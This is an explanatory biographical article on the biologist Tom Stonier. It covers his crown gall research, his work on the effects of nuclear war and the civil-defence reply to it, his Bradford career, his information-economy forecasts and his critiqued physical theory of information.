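# Tom Stonier: from plant biology to nuclear war, the information economy and machine intelligence

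## Stonier's life and his American work on plant tumours and nuclear war

Tom Stonier (1927–1999) was a biologist who turned to writing about nuclear war, the economics of information and the future of intelligent machines. As a young scientist in the United States he studied plant tumours, and in 1964 he published a book on what a hydrogen bomb would do to New York City, which made him well known. He spent the second half of his career at the University of Bradford, in northern England, as its first professor of science and society, a field that studies how science, technology and social life affect one another. There he came to argue that information is as basic a part of the universe as matter and energy, and that machines would one day be more intelligent than people.

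Goodman (1999) outlined Stonier's life in *Tom Stonier*, an obituary for the Guardian. Stonier's family, Jewish on his father's side, fled Hamburg for New York in 1939, when he was 12. He read biology at Drew University, took a doctorate at Yale in 1955, worked as a research associate at Rockefeller University and joined the biology faculty of Manhattan College, New York, in 1962. He moved to Bradford, in Britain, in 1973, took up the chair there in 1975, and died on 15 June 1999. Goodman wrote that people often called him the "professor of futurology". The label suits his later books much better than his early work, which was fairly narrow laboratory biology.

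### The crown gall puzzle

Crown gall is a plant tumour caused by a soil bacterium, *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*. It typically appears as a lump at the crown, where the trunk of a fruit tree, a walnut or a grapevine meets the roots. Kado (2014), in *Historical account on gaining insights on the mechanism of crown gall tumorigenesis*, pointed out that Fridiano Cavara isolated the bacterium from grapevines in Naples in 1897, though two Americans who published ten years later usually get the credit. By the time Stonier entered the field, the bacterium had long been identified, but nobody knew how it made a plant grow a tumour.

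Armin Braun worked at the Rockefeller institution that Stonier joined after Yale. Nester (2015), in *Agrobacterium*, describes Braun's findings from the 1940s onwards. Living bacteria had to be present to start a tumour, but it then kept growing without them. Tumour cells also multiplied in a dish that lacked auxin and cytokinin, two plant hormones that normal cells need for growth.

The older explanations could not easily account for this. In 1917 the plant pathologist Erwin Smith had blamed ammonia from bacteria trapped inside the plant's cells, and later workers blamed auxin, which the bacterium can make. Either substance ought to run out once the bacteria have gone. Braun concluded that an unknown product of the bacterium, which he called the tumour-inducing principle, changes the plant cell permanently. He suggested that it might be DNA, but he was slow to believe this himself, and the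 methods to test it did not yet exist.

In June 1960, Stonier published two papers on the bacterium in the *Journal of Bacteriology*. For the first, he labelled bacteria with radioactive phosphorus and sulphur and followed the labels. The bacteria released much of the phosphorus into the medium.

Phosphorus and sulphur offer a rough way to tell nucleic acids from proteins, because DNA and RNA contain phosphorus and no sulphur, while most proteins contain sulphur and little phosphorus. A bacterium that sheds a lot of phosphorus might be shedding nucleic acid, which was a candidate for Braun's principle. But phosphorus also occurs in plain phosphate, in cell membranes and in the small molecules that carry energy around a cell, and finding the label in the medium does not by itself show which of these sources it came from. Nor does it show whether any of the material enters a plant cell or turns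 one into a tumour. The result was compatible with a released nucleic acid as the agent but did not establish it.

Later experiments suggested that the bacterium does not simply leak its agent into the wound. Kado recounted that several groups put purified *Agrobacterium* DNA into plants and got no tumours. Braun and a colleague treated wounds with an enzyme that destroys DNA an hour or two before adding the bacteria, and tumours still grew. An enzyme that destroys RNA did suppress tumours at high doses, without harming the bacteria. If DNA was the agent, something had to protect it until it reached the plant cell, and researchers would not find it by examining loose material in the medium.

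The tumour-causing agent was DNA. Nester wrote that three lines of evidence began to converge around 1970. Allen Kerr in Australia found that a harmless strain became tumour-forming when it shared a plant with a virulent one. George Morel's laboratory in France found unusual compounds in tumours, whose type depended on the strain of bacterium that had started the tumour. Robert Hamilton in Pennsylvania found that bacteria kept at 36°C often lost their virulence permanently, which suggested that the heat had removed some detachable part. Ivo Zaenen, a student in Belgium, then identified this part as a very large plasmid, a piece of DNA separate from the bacterium's chromosome. All 11 virulent strains he examined had one, and none of the eight harmless strains did.

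Researchers still had to show that plasmid DNA ends up in the plant. Mary-Dell Chilton, Nester and their colleagues in Seattle cut a radioactive plasmid into fragments, separated the two strands of each, and mixed the fragments one at a time with DNA from tumours and from normal tissue. Single strands pair up faster when matching sequences are present, and one fragment paired faster with tumour DNA. By Kado's account, plasmid DNA made up only 0.0011 per cent of the DNA in a tumour cell. Kado had earlier been able to establish only that bacterial DNA made up no more than 0.02 per cent.

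Researchers worked out the rest of the mechanism over the next two decades. The bacterium cuts a single strand out of the plasmid, with a protein attached, and passes it through a secretion channel into the plant cell, where the strand inserts itself into the plant's chromosomes at random. Some of its genes code for enzymes that make auxin and cytokinin, which is why Braun's tumour cells needed no hormones from outside. Others code for enzymes that make the compounds Morel had noticed, which the bacterium feeds on. Biologists now use the same machinery to put genes of their choice into crops.

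Stonier's second paper of 1960 had less to do with the puzzle but has stayed useful for longer. He found that two strains of the bacterium produced a substance that inhibited 12 other strains. Growers around the world now protect their orchards from crown gall with an *Agrobacterium* strain called K84, which makes an antibiotic, agrocin 84, that acts against other strains.

Researchers still use Stonier's plate test to find out whether K84 will work in a given place. In *Assessing the Genetic Diversity of Agrobacterium tumefaciens in California Walnut Growing Regions*, Kluepfel, Zaid and colleagues used it on bacteria collected from 2005 onwards. They grew a spot of K84 in the middle of a plate and covered it with a thin layer of soft agar containing the strain under test. If the strain was sensitive, a clear halo appeared around the spot. They found that only 19 of 65 virulent strains were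 sensitive, which partly explains why Californian walnut growers had such mixed results with K84. Even when a strain was sensitive, resistant colonies of it were growing inside the halo within two or three days.

The two papers are also connected in a way that Stonier could not have foreseen. Kluepfel and colleagues used a version of the test that Kim and Farrand had modified for a 1997 study of one type of tumour-inducing plasmid. That plasmid also carries the genes that make a bacterium susceptible to agrocin 84.

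### A twenty-megaton bomb on Manhattan

In 1961 Stonier gave the New York Academy of Sciences a report on the biological and environmental effects a 20-megaton bomb would have if dropped on Manhattan. A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT, and this bomb would be more than a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

The report grew into a book for the lay reader, *Nuclear Disaster* (Stonier, 1964). His publisher promised an answer "free of political obscurity or popular myth" to the question of what such a bomb would do to New York, Chicago, San Francisco or any other city. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, wrote the foreword. The American edition has 225 pages, 15 of them bibliography, and Penguin published a British edition the same year. According to Goodman, the book drew worldwide attention and made Stonier a pioneer of peace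 studies.

Stonier's subject was the biological and environmental damage of nuclear war, which depends on how one effect leads to another, such as when fire breaks out in a city with no water pressure or disease spreads among people already weakened by radiation. Official thinking tended to start from the single weapon. At congressional hearings in 1959, published as *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, Frank Shelton, the technical director of the Defense Atomic Support Agency, told the committee that the effect of a war is the sum of the effects of the weapons on their individual targets.

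PEN America's *Atomic Warfare*, an unsigned and undated essay, describes a bomb of the same size exploding over Columbus Circle in Manhattan. It doesn't refer to Stonier, so its figures are not his, but it gives a fair idea of how such a chain unfolds. The explosion leaves a crater covering about twenty blocks. Severe blast damage reaches 8 miles, where houses are gone and large buildings are shells. At 15 miles, frame houses still stand but have lost their doors and glass. The heat sets clothing alight at 21 miles and burns bare skin at 31.

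These effects then make one another worse. Within those 21 miles about two million fires start, some from the heat and some from broken gas and electric lines, and they may merge into a firestorm. Firefighters cannot get through because rubble blocks the streets out to 15 miles, and there is no water pressure. People in shelters die of carbon monoxide poisoning. The blocked roads also keep out food and medicine, so the injured go untreated. Radiation makes the survivors more vulnerable to infection just as the water supply becomes contaminated.

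The distances in accounts like this grow more slowly with the size of the bomb than most people expect. Blast energy spreads through a volume, and volume increases with the cube of distance, so the radius at which a given pressure occurs increases only with the cube root of the yield:

new radius = old radius × (new yield ÷ old yield)^(1/3)

According to the 1959 hearings, brick apartment houses collapse within 7 miles of a 10-megaton burst. Doubling the yield to 20 megatons multiplies that radius by only 1.26, to about 8.8 miles. (This calculation illustrates the rule and is not Stonier's.) The area of collapse grows from about 154 square miles to about 244, which is less than two separate 10-megaton bombs would flatten. A 20-megaton bomb is so terrible for New York because a circle with a radius of nearly nine miles takes in so much of the city.

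Stonier also considered the effects of nuclear war beyond the city. In the summer of 1963 he told a House subcommittee on civil defence that fallout would leave large numbers of sick plants in the countryside, which are ideal breeding grounds for insects. It would also kill many of the birds, skunks and other vertebrates that eat insects. He did not claim to know which species would break out, but he thought the assault on plant life "would make the locust plagues of Biblical times look like tea parties". The argument resembles crown gall, in which something removes the normal restraints on growth and the growth then continues by itself, though Stonier need not have got the idea from there.

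### The civil-defence reply

The quotation survives in the introduction to *Environmental Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Ayres, 1965), a three-volume study that Ayres wrote at the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, for the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense. Ayres listed Stonier among the outside experts who had reviewed drafts or supplied information and suggestions, but made clear that none of them was responsible for his conclusions. He quoted the insect passage as one of three examples of "surprisingly catastrophic notions". The other two came from analysts at RAND, the military think tank, and he called all three sources highly respectable. He was more critical of scientists with "anti-nuclear" sentiments, saying he could hardly find a statement on the environment in their writings that did not hint at extreme disaster.

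Ayres thought recent studies had shown that effective shelters were affordable in at least some circumstances. The remaining argument was about the conditions people would face when they came out. If the land could not feed them, or if epidemics and insects killed them, shelters would only delay their deaths.

Ayres's main objection to the pessimists was that they confused the worst case with the likely one. The worst case for a fire or an epidemic is easy to work out, because in principle either can spread everywhere, but the likely case is very hard to work out. His example was a 1946 newspaper report that an ounce of botulinus toxin could kill everyone in the United States and Canada. That would require someone to deliver an exactly equal dose to every person and waste none. Ayres suspected that even 100,000 deaths was too high for any plausible attack. He argued that real fires, plagues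 and pest outbreaks stop somewhere, and that the useful question is what stops them.

Ayres also questioned scientists' motives. He thought many of them believed that war was less likely if people expected annihilation, and so saw any less dire account as almost treasonous. This may well describe some of the literature, but the same suspicion applies to Ayres, whose own client had an interest in survivable wars. The argument about motives also doesn't resolve the question about insects.

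Ayres agreed with Stonier about insects more than the introduction suggests. In his summary volume he accepted that anything that seriously weakens plants, including radiation, makes them vulnerable to pests, that one-crop farming makes outbreaks easier, and that an outbreak might soon be uncontrollable if farmers could not intervene in time. His radiation data also support Stonier's other premise, at least in part. He put the lethal dose for mammals at 300 to 800 roentgens (the unit of exposure then in use) and the dose needed just to sterilise insects at 1,000 to 6,000.

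Ayres disagreed with Stonier about what would happen after the birds and skunks died. He noted that most animals that eat insects are other insects and their relatives, so the loss of vertebrates would matter less than it seems. Fallout would also kill many insects directly. Eggs and larvae sit close to the surface of leaves, where the dose from beta radiation, which penetrates only a short way, can be a hundred times the dose from gamma rays. Bark beetles are an exception because several centimetres of bark shield their young, which is important for forests.

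Overall, Ayres expected smaller losses to insects than American farmers had suffered a century earlier, provided that farmers went back to mixed crops and rotation and saved their insecticide for the worst outbreaks. That would be a lot to expect of people who had just been through a nuclear war. Still, Stonier's "tea parties" prediction looks like a worst case presented as a forecast, which is the habit Ayres complained of, although the mechanism behind it was sound.

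The reach of fires would also differ greatly between the worst day and an ordinary one. Ayres estimated that a 10-megaton weapon could start fires 18 miles away on a clear day and about 6 miles away on a moderately cloudy one, but hardly any under heavy cloud. If his clear-day figure scales with the cube root of the yield, a 20-megaton bomb could start fires about 23 miles away, so the PEN America essay's figure of 21 miles is reasonable for a clear day. He thought that in the forested parts of the country, conditions would make it impossible to stop a fire from spreading about 6 per cent of the time in high summer and almost never in winter.

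Stonier thought deaths from infection might rise tenfold from their 1960s level after a nuclear war. He expected nothing like the Black Death, though, because survivors would still understand sanitation and many would be immune through vaccination.

Ayres was least convincing on nature as a whole. He saw no reason to think that a nuclear attack would permanently upset its balance, partly because he believed the planet had absorbed greater shocks, such as the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883, which he put at 20,000 megatons. But a volcano does not spread fission products over farmland, and he admitted that equal energy need not mean equal harm to living things. He said this kind of reasoning in general deserved only "minimal" confidence. He thought dust thrown into the stratosphere would most likely cause a temporary cold spell of a few degrees, although he would not rule out a new ice age after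 a war of more than 10,000 megatons. His summary of effects on the weather omits smoke from burning cities, which was central to the "nuclear winter" debate in the 1980s.

Food worried Ayres most, and on this subject he and Stonier nearly agreed. Modern farms need fuel, fertiliser, machinery, seed and transport, so Ayres expected food production to survive an attack less well than the population would. He compared two large hypothetical attacks on the United States, one on military forces and one on both military forces and cities, each with and without the protective measures then available.

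| Attack | Protection | People surviving | Farm production surviving | Calories per head, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military targets | None | 68% | 25% | 12.2% |
| Military targets | Available measures | 88% | 35% | 13.3% |
| Military targets and cities | None | 19% | 13% | 22.7% |
| Military targets and cities | Available measures | 38% | 21% | 18.5% |

When Ayres wrote, the country held somewhat more than a year's food, which would help for a time. But the surpluses were shrinking, and he thought they might be gone in three or four years. By Ayres's figures, protection would double the number of survivors in the attack that included cities, leaving less food for each.

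## Science and society at Bradford, and the information economy

Bradford was a likely place for a biologist with Stonier's interests. It had grown out of a technical college and become a university only in 1966. Its first vice-chancellor, the chemist Ted Edwards, and his deputy, Robert McKinlay, wanted to balance its engineering and science with interdisciplinary subjects. They set out to build centres for development studies, European studies, and science and society, and they backed a plan for a school of peace studies. That school began in 1973, the year Stonier arrived, when he was already known in the field for *Nuclear Disaster*. Accounts differ on how much he had to do with the school.

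### Who founded peace studies

Goodman wrote that Stonier founded the school. Later writers, citing a 1991 chapter by McKinlay, say instead that Adam Curle, the first professor of peace studies, made Stonier a visiting professor soon after the department opened. McKinlay's version is much more likely to be right.

According to the University of Bradford's *UK's first Peace Studies turns 50*, Edwards and McKinlay agreed in 1964 that they would found a school of peace studies when the time was right. Stonier was then teaching biology in New York. By the end of the decade, the Quakers had the same idea and had approached several British universities, but only Bradford would help pay for it. A public appeal raised £75,000 in less than ten weeks, and the university matched the sum. Curle, who had worked on conflicts in Africa and Asia, then gave up a post at Harvard to take the chair.

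Curle also seems to have done most of the work of setting up the department. According to Archives Hub, an online catalogue of British archives, he designed the courses, steered the plans through the university, recruited the students and appointed the staff. The university's account names six of his early appointments, but Stonier is not among them. One of the six, Tom Woodhouse, joined as a research assistant. In *Adam Curle*, Woodhouse (2010) called Curle the department's founding professor.

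A list of early staff could easily leave out a visiting professor, so Stonier's absence from it is no evidence against McKinlay. McKinlay had helped to create the school, so he was not a neutral witness, but he was a senior officer of the university at the time and would have known who held which post. The librarians who describe the University of Bradford's *University Collection* call his two histories of the institution "definitive". Goodman wrote within a fortnight of Stonier's death and probably turned Stonier's early association with the school into a claim that he founded it.

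### The chair in science and society

Stonier took up his chair in science and society at Bradford in 1975. The subject suited a university whose founders had committed it to the "application of knowledge to human welfare".

Science and society did not survive as a separate school. Archives Hub's *The University of Bradford Archive* includes a later list of the university's seven academic schools, from engineering and informatics to management and social and international studies, and science and society is not among them. Its courses may have moved into one of the larger schools or ended. Peace studies survived, although Margaret Thatcher's government suspected it in the 1980s of being a campaign against nuclear weapons. It passed an official inspection and now has more than 600 master's students.

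### Information as a resource

At Bradford, Stonier turned to economics. His main book on the subject was *The Wealth of Information: A Profile of the Post-Industrial Economy* (1983). By "post-industrial economy" he meant what people now usually call an information economy, in which producing and handling information matters more than farming or manufacturing.

The argument starts from the claim that information is a productive resource, meaning something that goes into making goods and services, as land, labour, machinery, materials and energy do. Information in this setting includes designs, weather forecasts, computer programs and the know-how of a skilled worker. (Stonier later gave the word a much wider, physical meaning.)

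He then argued that information can replace the other resources. Two simple examples, which are not his, show how. A better cutting pattern replaces some material because it lets a tailor get more shirts out of the same roll of cloth. A thermostat saves fuel by registering when a room is warm enough. Stonier (1984), in *Thinking about thinking machines*, pointed out that a computer in a factory can decide when to switch a machine on or off, or in what plane to drill a piece of metal. A machinist used to make those decisions, so the program replaces some of the machinist's labour.

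This has a limit, because even a perfect pattern cannot make a shirt without cloth. But information has an advantage over cloth and fuel because using it does not use it up. The same pattern works as well for a thousand rolls of cloth as for one, and a second factory can have it without the first losing it.

Steam power extended human muscle and moved Western economies from agriculture to industry. Stonier thought that computers, which extend the brain, were moving the same economies from industry to information. He compared this change to the mechanization of farming, which allowed a few farmers to grow more food than many had grown before, while most of the others went to work elsewhere. He expected automation to do the same to factories, which would keep producing goods with far fewer workers.

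The timing of this claim made sense. Older automatic machinery did one job and paid for itself only over very long production runs. According to *The future of work* (1982), an article in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, at least 75 per cent of manufactured goods came from shorter runs, so automation had not suited most manufacturing. The microprocessor changed this because a factory could reprogram a machine for the next job instead of replacing it.

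Stonier's argument ends with education, which mattered most to him. If information is the leading resource, teaching people to find, use and produce it adds to what an economy can make, much as building a factory once did. It also prepares people for other work when factories no longer employ them. Goodman recalled that Stonier called education the most important investment in any society's future, and that Stonier had campaigned since the early 1970s for schools to change along with computers.

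He thought the change was already under way. In *The electronic future*, a lecture to the information specialists' association Aslib, Stonier (1982) said that "we have slipped into a new society without quite noticing it". He said people were still "bumbling along in the old ways" while an information revolution overtook them. His 1985 book, *The Communicative Society*, had the subtitle "a new era in human history".

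### One worker in ten

Stonier also predicted a decline in factory work. The 1987 economics paper *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational* reported his 1981 forecast that, by early in the 21st century, no more than 10 per cent of the labour force would be needed to provide "all our material needs".

Whether he was right depends on which jobs count. By the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, farming and manufacturing employed about 14 per cent of the American labour force in 2000 and about 9 per cent in 2024. On this narrow definition the forecast came true, though somewhat late. But people also need houses and raw materials, and adding construction and mining raises the share to about 19 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2024. This still leaves out the drivers and shop workers who deliver and sell the goods.

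Trade makes Stonier's prediction look more accurate than it was. The United States imports far more goods than it exports, so some of the people who meet its material needs work in factories in China, Mexico and elsewhere. In these figures, an American factory job that moved abroad looks the same as one lost to automation. Stonier's 10 per cent referred to how much labour the goods require, so the employment share of one importing country cannot fully test it. He was right about the direction of the change but probably too optimistic about its speed.

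Others drew much more alarming conclusions from the same technology. In his Durham master's thesis, *The effects of microelectronics on employment and education*, Speirs (1984) thanked Stonier for his help. Speirs thought that Britain might have 10 to 12 million unemployed by some point between 1994 and 1999 if it clung to the old work ethic. He wanted the country to pay people a generous income to pursue activities of their choice, and to build a huge education industry in which anyone could learn about anything. British unemployment fell between 1994 and 1999 and stayed below 3 million.

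Economists at the time had good reason to distrust such forecasts. Thornton and Wheelock (1980), in *Technology and Employment*, complained that predictions about the microprocessor ranged from an economic boom to mass unemployment, and that many rested on limited analysis and ignored the history of the labour market. They were criticising forecasts in general, and their summary does not single out Stonier. In *Futures with Microelectronics*, Ernest Braun (1981), a technology policy specialist at Aston University (not the Armin Braun who studied crown gall), called the debate a modified re-run of the one about automation in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

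The predictions made in that earlier debate had not come true. According to Granter's (2008) *A dream of ease*, a history of predictions about the end of work, the sociologist Daniel Bell wrote in 1956 that automatic controls made it possible to eliminate workers from production completely. Two years later another writer called a three-day week "imminent". In 1962 the political scientist Sebastian De Grazia observed that wise people had predicted more free time every half-century since the industrial revolution, and that "up to now they have all been wrong about it".

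One explanation for the failures is that people's wants grow along with production. Granter traced this idea through several writers, including the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, who argued that American businesses promoted consumer spending in the early twentieth century partly because they feared that workers would choose free time over more goods. If a radio takes half as many hours to make, people may work the same hours as before and buy a radio and a car. C. Lester Hogan, an executive at a large American chip maker, said that "advancing technology never reduces employment in the long run". So far, American employment figures are consistent with his claim: about 100 million people had jobs in 1981, and about 161 million in 2024.

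Stonier had a fair reply to his critics, since his figure was only for the number of people needed to supply material goods, not the number who would have work. His comparison with farming suggests that most of the others would find jobs, because the people who left the land eventually found other work. The critics' history of the labour market therefore supports him on this point and counts mainly against those who forecast permanent mass unemployment.

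The reply is weaker on what happens in the meantime. Stonier could see the problem in Bradford, which had grown rich on wool. The industry declined steeply from the 1960s, more because of foreign competition and poor investment than because of computers. New jobs in offices and universities may keep up a country's total employment without helping a 50-year-old weaver much. Stonier's answer was education, but it takes years to work and depends on suitable jobs being available nearby afterwards.

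*The Information Society and the Information Economy*, a later online essay that draws on the historian of information technology James Beniger, objects to the word "post-industrial" on the grounds that industrial economies have always had large information sectors. Railways and steelworks needed many clerks. Computers spread quickly because they could replace typewriters, adding machines, punch-card tabulators and people employed to do calculations. IBM was already a huge company before it sold any computers.

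How serious this is for Stonier depends on what counts as information work. In *Information Resources and Economic Productivity*, Jonscher (1983) built a formal model of the American economy with two sectors, one containing all the labour and capital used to process and handle information, and the other covering production. On that definition, a payroll clerk at a steelworks belongs to the information sector, as a payroll clerk in 1910 would have. Stonier's sharp break between an industrial age and an information age then looks more like a gradual shift that was well under way before the microchip. His argument that fewer people would be needed to make things does not depend on a sharp break.

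### Computers in the home and the classroom

In the 1984 article in which he predicted machines more intelligent than people, Stonier also predicted that children would learn most of their reading, writing and arithmetic at home on cheap computers, along with the basics of the sciences and humanities. He expected good educational software to flood the market during the 1980s. In 1985 he and Cathy Conlin published *The Three Cs*, whose title replaces the "three Rs" with children, computers and communication.

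Stonier thought schools would still have plenty to do. Primary schools would concentrate on social and physical skills, through play, sport, field trips and work with machinery. In secondary schools, pupils would spend most of their time on projects they had chosen, and the teacher would become a "knowledge counselor" who treated them as junior colleagues. Stonier thought the classroom of his day was only an extension of the Victorian one, which had made learning a chore, and that computers would make it fun again.

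He also wanted children to write programs, because he believed this would teach them precision, logic and orderly problem-solving. He put the idea into practice through Valiant Technology, which he founded with Dave Catlin. According to *Technology for Education*, a page about Valiant by the retailer STEMfinity, the company started in 1985 with the launch of a robot called Turtle.

A turtle of this kind is a small robot that draws on the floor as it moves. To draw a square, a child tells it to go forward and turn right 90 degrees, four times. A triangle is harder. Many children know that each corner of an equal-sided triangle measures 60 degrees, so they tell the turtle to turn 60 degrees, and it draws part of a hexagon. The turtle has to turn through the outside angle, which is 120 degrees. The child can see at once that something is wrong and has to work out why.

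Stonier's hopes for children like these went well beyond his evidence. He thought computers would improve their minds so much that they would almost amount to a new subspecies, which he called *Homo sapiens cerebrus*, and that this group would eventually dominate everyone who did not take up computers. He presented this as good news. But if children learn the basics at home, those whose parents cannot afford a computer or have no time to help start behind, and Stonier offered no plan for them in the article.

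Some of his other predictions about the home have held up very well. He expected people to work from home over communication links, shop remotely, move money electronically and control their heating and lighting by computer, all of which are now ordinary. The prediction about the three Rs has failed so far. Most homes in rich countries have had a suitable machine for many years, yet most children still learn to read, write and count at school. Stonier treated teaching mainly as supplying information and motivation. A school also provides a fixed time to work, other children, and an adult who notices when someone is stuck, and it looks after children while their parents work.

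## Information as a physical quantity

In his economics, Stonier treated information as a resource that people produce and use. In *Information and the Internal Structure of the Universe* (1990), he made the much larger claim that information is part of the physical universe and existed long before anyone could use it.

Engineers built steam engines for generations before anyone worked out thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Stonier thought computers had reached the same stage, so science needed a theory of information (Gil Maza and Marijuán, 1996, *La información, ¿abstracción o realidad?*). In an email headed *Definition of information*, Stonier (1999) put information science about 200 years behind physics. Physicists define energy as the capacity to do work, and he modelled his definition of information on this. In the *Introduction* (1997) to a later book, he defined information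 as the capacity to organise a system.

His case that information exists outside the mind rested largely on examples. DNA carried the instructions for building organisms for billions of years before human brains existed, as Janus (2017) recounted in *Objektivistički pristup informaciji Toma Stoniera*, a Croatian master's thesis on the theory. A book translated into Arabic means almost nothing to someone who reads only English, yet it holds virtually the same linguistic information. Stonier also imagined a stone engraved in a language that nobody alive understands, and asked whether we could really say it held no information until someone found a key to the language. In the chapter *Information Physics* (1990), he wrote that information "does not have to have meaning to exist".

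These examples make a good case that patterns exist whether or not anyone reads them, but they do not show that information is an ingredient of the world alongside matter and energy. A pattern can be real and still be only an arrangement of other things, as a queue is an arrangement of people.

### Shannon, Wiener and Boltzmann

Engineers already had a quantity called information. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced it in 1948 to measure how efficiently a telephone line or telegraph carries messages:

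H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible symbol, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. The answer is in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47, because the result is more predictable. The measure does not depend on meaning. A page of random letters has more Shannon information than a page of English because the next letter is harder to guess.

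Stonier used "information" in nearly the opposite sense. For him, the random page is disorganised and so holds little information. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had earlier taken a similar view. *A few exciting words* (Bawden and Robinson, 2014) points out that Wiener published essentially the same measure as Shannon in the same year but connected it with organisation. Wiener took entropy to measure disorganisation and wrote that "the one is simply the negative of the other".

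Entropy came from the study of steam engines, and the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained it in terms of molecules. A glass of water looks the same however its molecules happen to be arranged. Entropy measures how many of these microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can see:

S = k ln W

S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Ink spreads through a tank of water because vastly more arrangements have the ink spread out than gathered in one corner.

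The logarithm makes the combined entropy of two separate systems equal to the sum of their entropies. If one system has 10 possible arrangements and another has 20, the pair has 200, because any arrangement of one can go with any arrangement of the other. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

### From organisation to an equation

Stonier started from the premise that any organised system contains information. He treated organisation as evidence that information has acted on matter or energy, just as a shadow is evidence that light has met a solid object. In the chapter *Information and Entropy* (1990), he added the premise that organisation reflects the ordered arrangement of a system's parts. Since order is the opposite of disorder, he concluded that "information and disorder are inversely related".

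Gil Maza and Marijuán set out how he got from there to an equation. Stonier took W in Boltzmann's formula as a measure of disorder, which makes disorder equal to exp(S/k). He took order to be one divided by disorder, and information to be proportional to order. This gives:

I = c · exp(−S/k)

I is the information in the system, S is its entropy and k is Boltzmann's constant. Exp is the exponential function, which reverses the natural logarithm, and c is a constant equal to the information the system would have at zero entropy. Each time the entropy rises by k, the information falls to about 37 per cent of what it was.

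The weak step is going from "opposite" to "one divided by". Debt is the opposite of savings, but we subtract it rather than divide by it. Wiener had used a minus sign. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, in *What Is Life?* (1944), did write order as one over disorder, but he kept the logarithm, which makes his version equivalent to Wiener's. Gil Maza and Marijuán called this step the main point for discussion. They left open whether order adds or multiplies, and settled for the claim that information and entropy move in opposite directions.

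It matters a good deal which is right. Suppose two identical crystals each have a tenth of the information they would have at zero entropy. Together they should also have a tenth of their combined maximum. But their entropies add, so the exponential factors multiply, and the equation gives one hundredth. With three crystals it gives one thousandth. The result depends on whether we count the crystals as one system or several, and no fixed value of c can correct this.

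Stonier does not seem to have solved the problem. In emails to colleagues in 1997 and 1999, he defended the theory without mentioning the problem. He could have found the answer in the other half of his work, where he converted entropy into bits.

### Melting ice

Stonier equated one joule per kelvin with about 10²³ bits. This follows from Boltzmann's formula, because one bit is a choice between two alternatives and doubling the number of arrangements raises the entropy by k ln 2. Dividing one joule per kelvin by k ln 2 gives 1.04 × 10²³. *Information and the Internal Structure of the Universe* includes calculations for a crystal and for trypsin, a digestive enzyme that loses its shape when heated.

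Ice is a simpler case. When it melts, its entropy rises by about 22 joules per kelvin for each mole, which is 18 grams, or 6.02 × 10²³ molecules. In bits:

22 × (1.04 × 10²³) ÷ (6.02 × 10²³) ≈ 3.8 bits per molecule

In Stonier's terms, each molecule loses 3.8 bits of organisation when ice melts, which means that the liquid has about 14 times as many arrangements per molecule as the ice.

Under the exponential equation, the information in one mole of the same ice would fall by a factor of exp(1.6 × 10²⁴), a number with about 7 × 10²³ digits, leaving practically none. The two results disagree because the bits measure the logarithm of Stonier's I. If he had defined information as that logarithm, it would have added properly, and his theory would have been much closer to Wiener's.

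The conversion is sound but not new. According to Bawden and Robinson, the physicist Leo Szilard assigned an entropy of k log 2 to a single yes-or-no measurement in 1929. In 1997 Pedro Marijuán, who had written about Stonier's theory with Gil Maza, suggested on an email list that the conversion matched a known figure for the energy used in computing. Stonier (1997), in an email headed *Information and Meaning*, replied that he had reached it independently in the late 1980s and that his version was clearer.

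Stonier described joules per kelvin as energy, but they are units of entropy, and converting entropy to energy requires a temperature. At room temperature, 10²³ bits correspond to roughly 300 joules, and at a tenth of that temperature to about 30.

### Crystals and cells

Stonier also wanted evolution to go on adding information without limit, which his equation does not allow. A system cannot have fewer than one arrangement, so its entropy cannot fall below zero and its information cannot rise above c. A perfect crystal at absolute zero has reached this maximum, while a warm living cell is far below its own. Gil Maza and Marijuán noted that removing the limit would mean changing the third law of thermodynamics, which sets the minimum for entropy, and that physicists and engineers find negative entropy implausible. By 1999 Stonier was calling entropy a "ridiculous concept" that science could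 replace with loss of organisation, although his equation depends on entropy.

The trouble probably comes from the premise that organisation is order, which León (1996) called "very debatable" in *Living Being as Informed Systems*. A gene is useful because its sequence does not simply repeat, unlike the pattern that makes a crystal orderly. A stretch of DNA that codes for a working protein may have almost the same entropy as a scrambled stretch of the same length, so entropy can hardly distinguish them.

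León's other objection was that Stonier ignored codes. We cannot work out from physical laws alone which amino acid (a building block of proteins) a triplet of DNA letters stands for, because that depends on a code that León thought was at least partly arbitrary. This is a serious gap in Stonier's theory, since DNA was one of his best examples of information at work in nature.

### Trading information for energy

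Stonier pictured matter, energy and information as the corners of a triangle. Adding energy to matter makes its particles move randomly, which we notice as heat. Adding information binds them into fixed patterns, which we notice as structure. He thought information and energy could also be converted into each other.

One of Stonier's examples, according to Janus, was that a plant cell can split water at 25°C, while a simpler physical system needs more than 1,000°C. He took this to show that organisation lets a system do work that would otherwise require great heat. That is true, but the cell still needs energy to split the water. Its organisation lets it get that energy from sunlight instead of heat.

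Stonier also divided information into two kinds. Structural information holds a system in a stable arrangement, as in the metal of a steam engine. Kinetic information pushes a system into an unstable state from which it can do work. Grathoff (2017), in *Stonier's Definition for Kinetic and Structural Information Revised*, kept structural information but objected that Stonier's kinetic information was the same thing on a shorter timescale, since both depend on how particles are arranged in space. She wanted to reserve the term "kinetic information" for patterns in time, such as the sequence of dense and thin air that reaches an ear as sound.

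### Infons

Stonier reasoned that if matter and energy come in particles, information might too. He called the hypothetical particle an infon. It would have neither mass nor momentum, but its movement would accompany a reorganisation of matter. In his 1999 email he said he had speculated about infons "to focus attention on the 'physical' reality of information".

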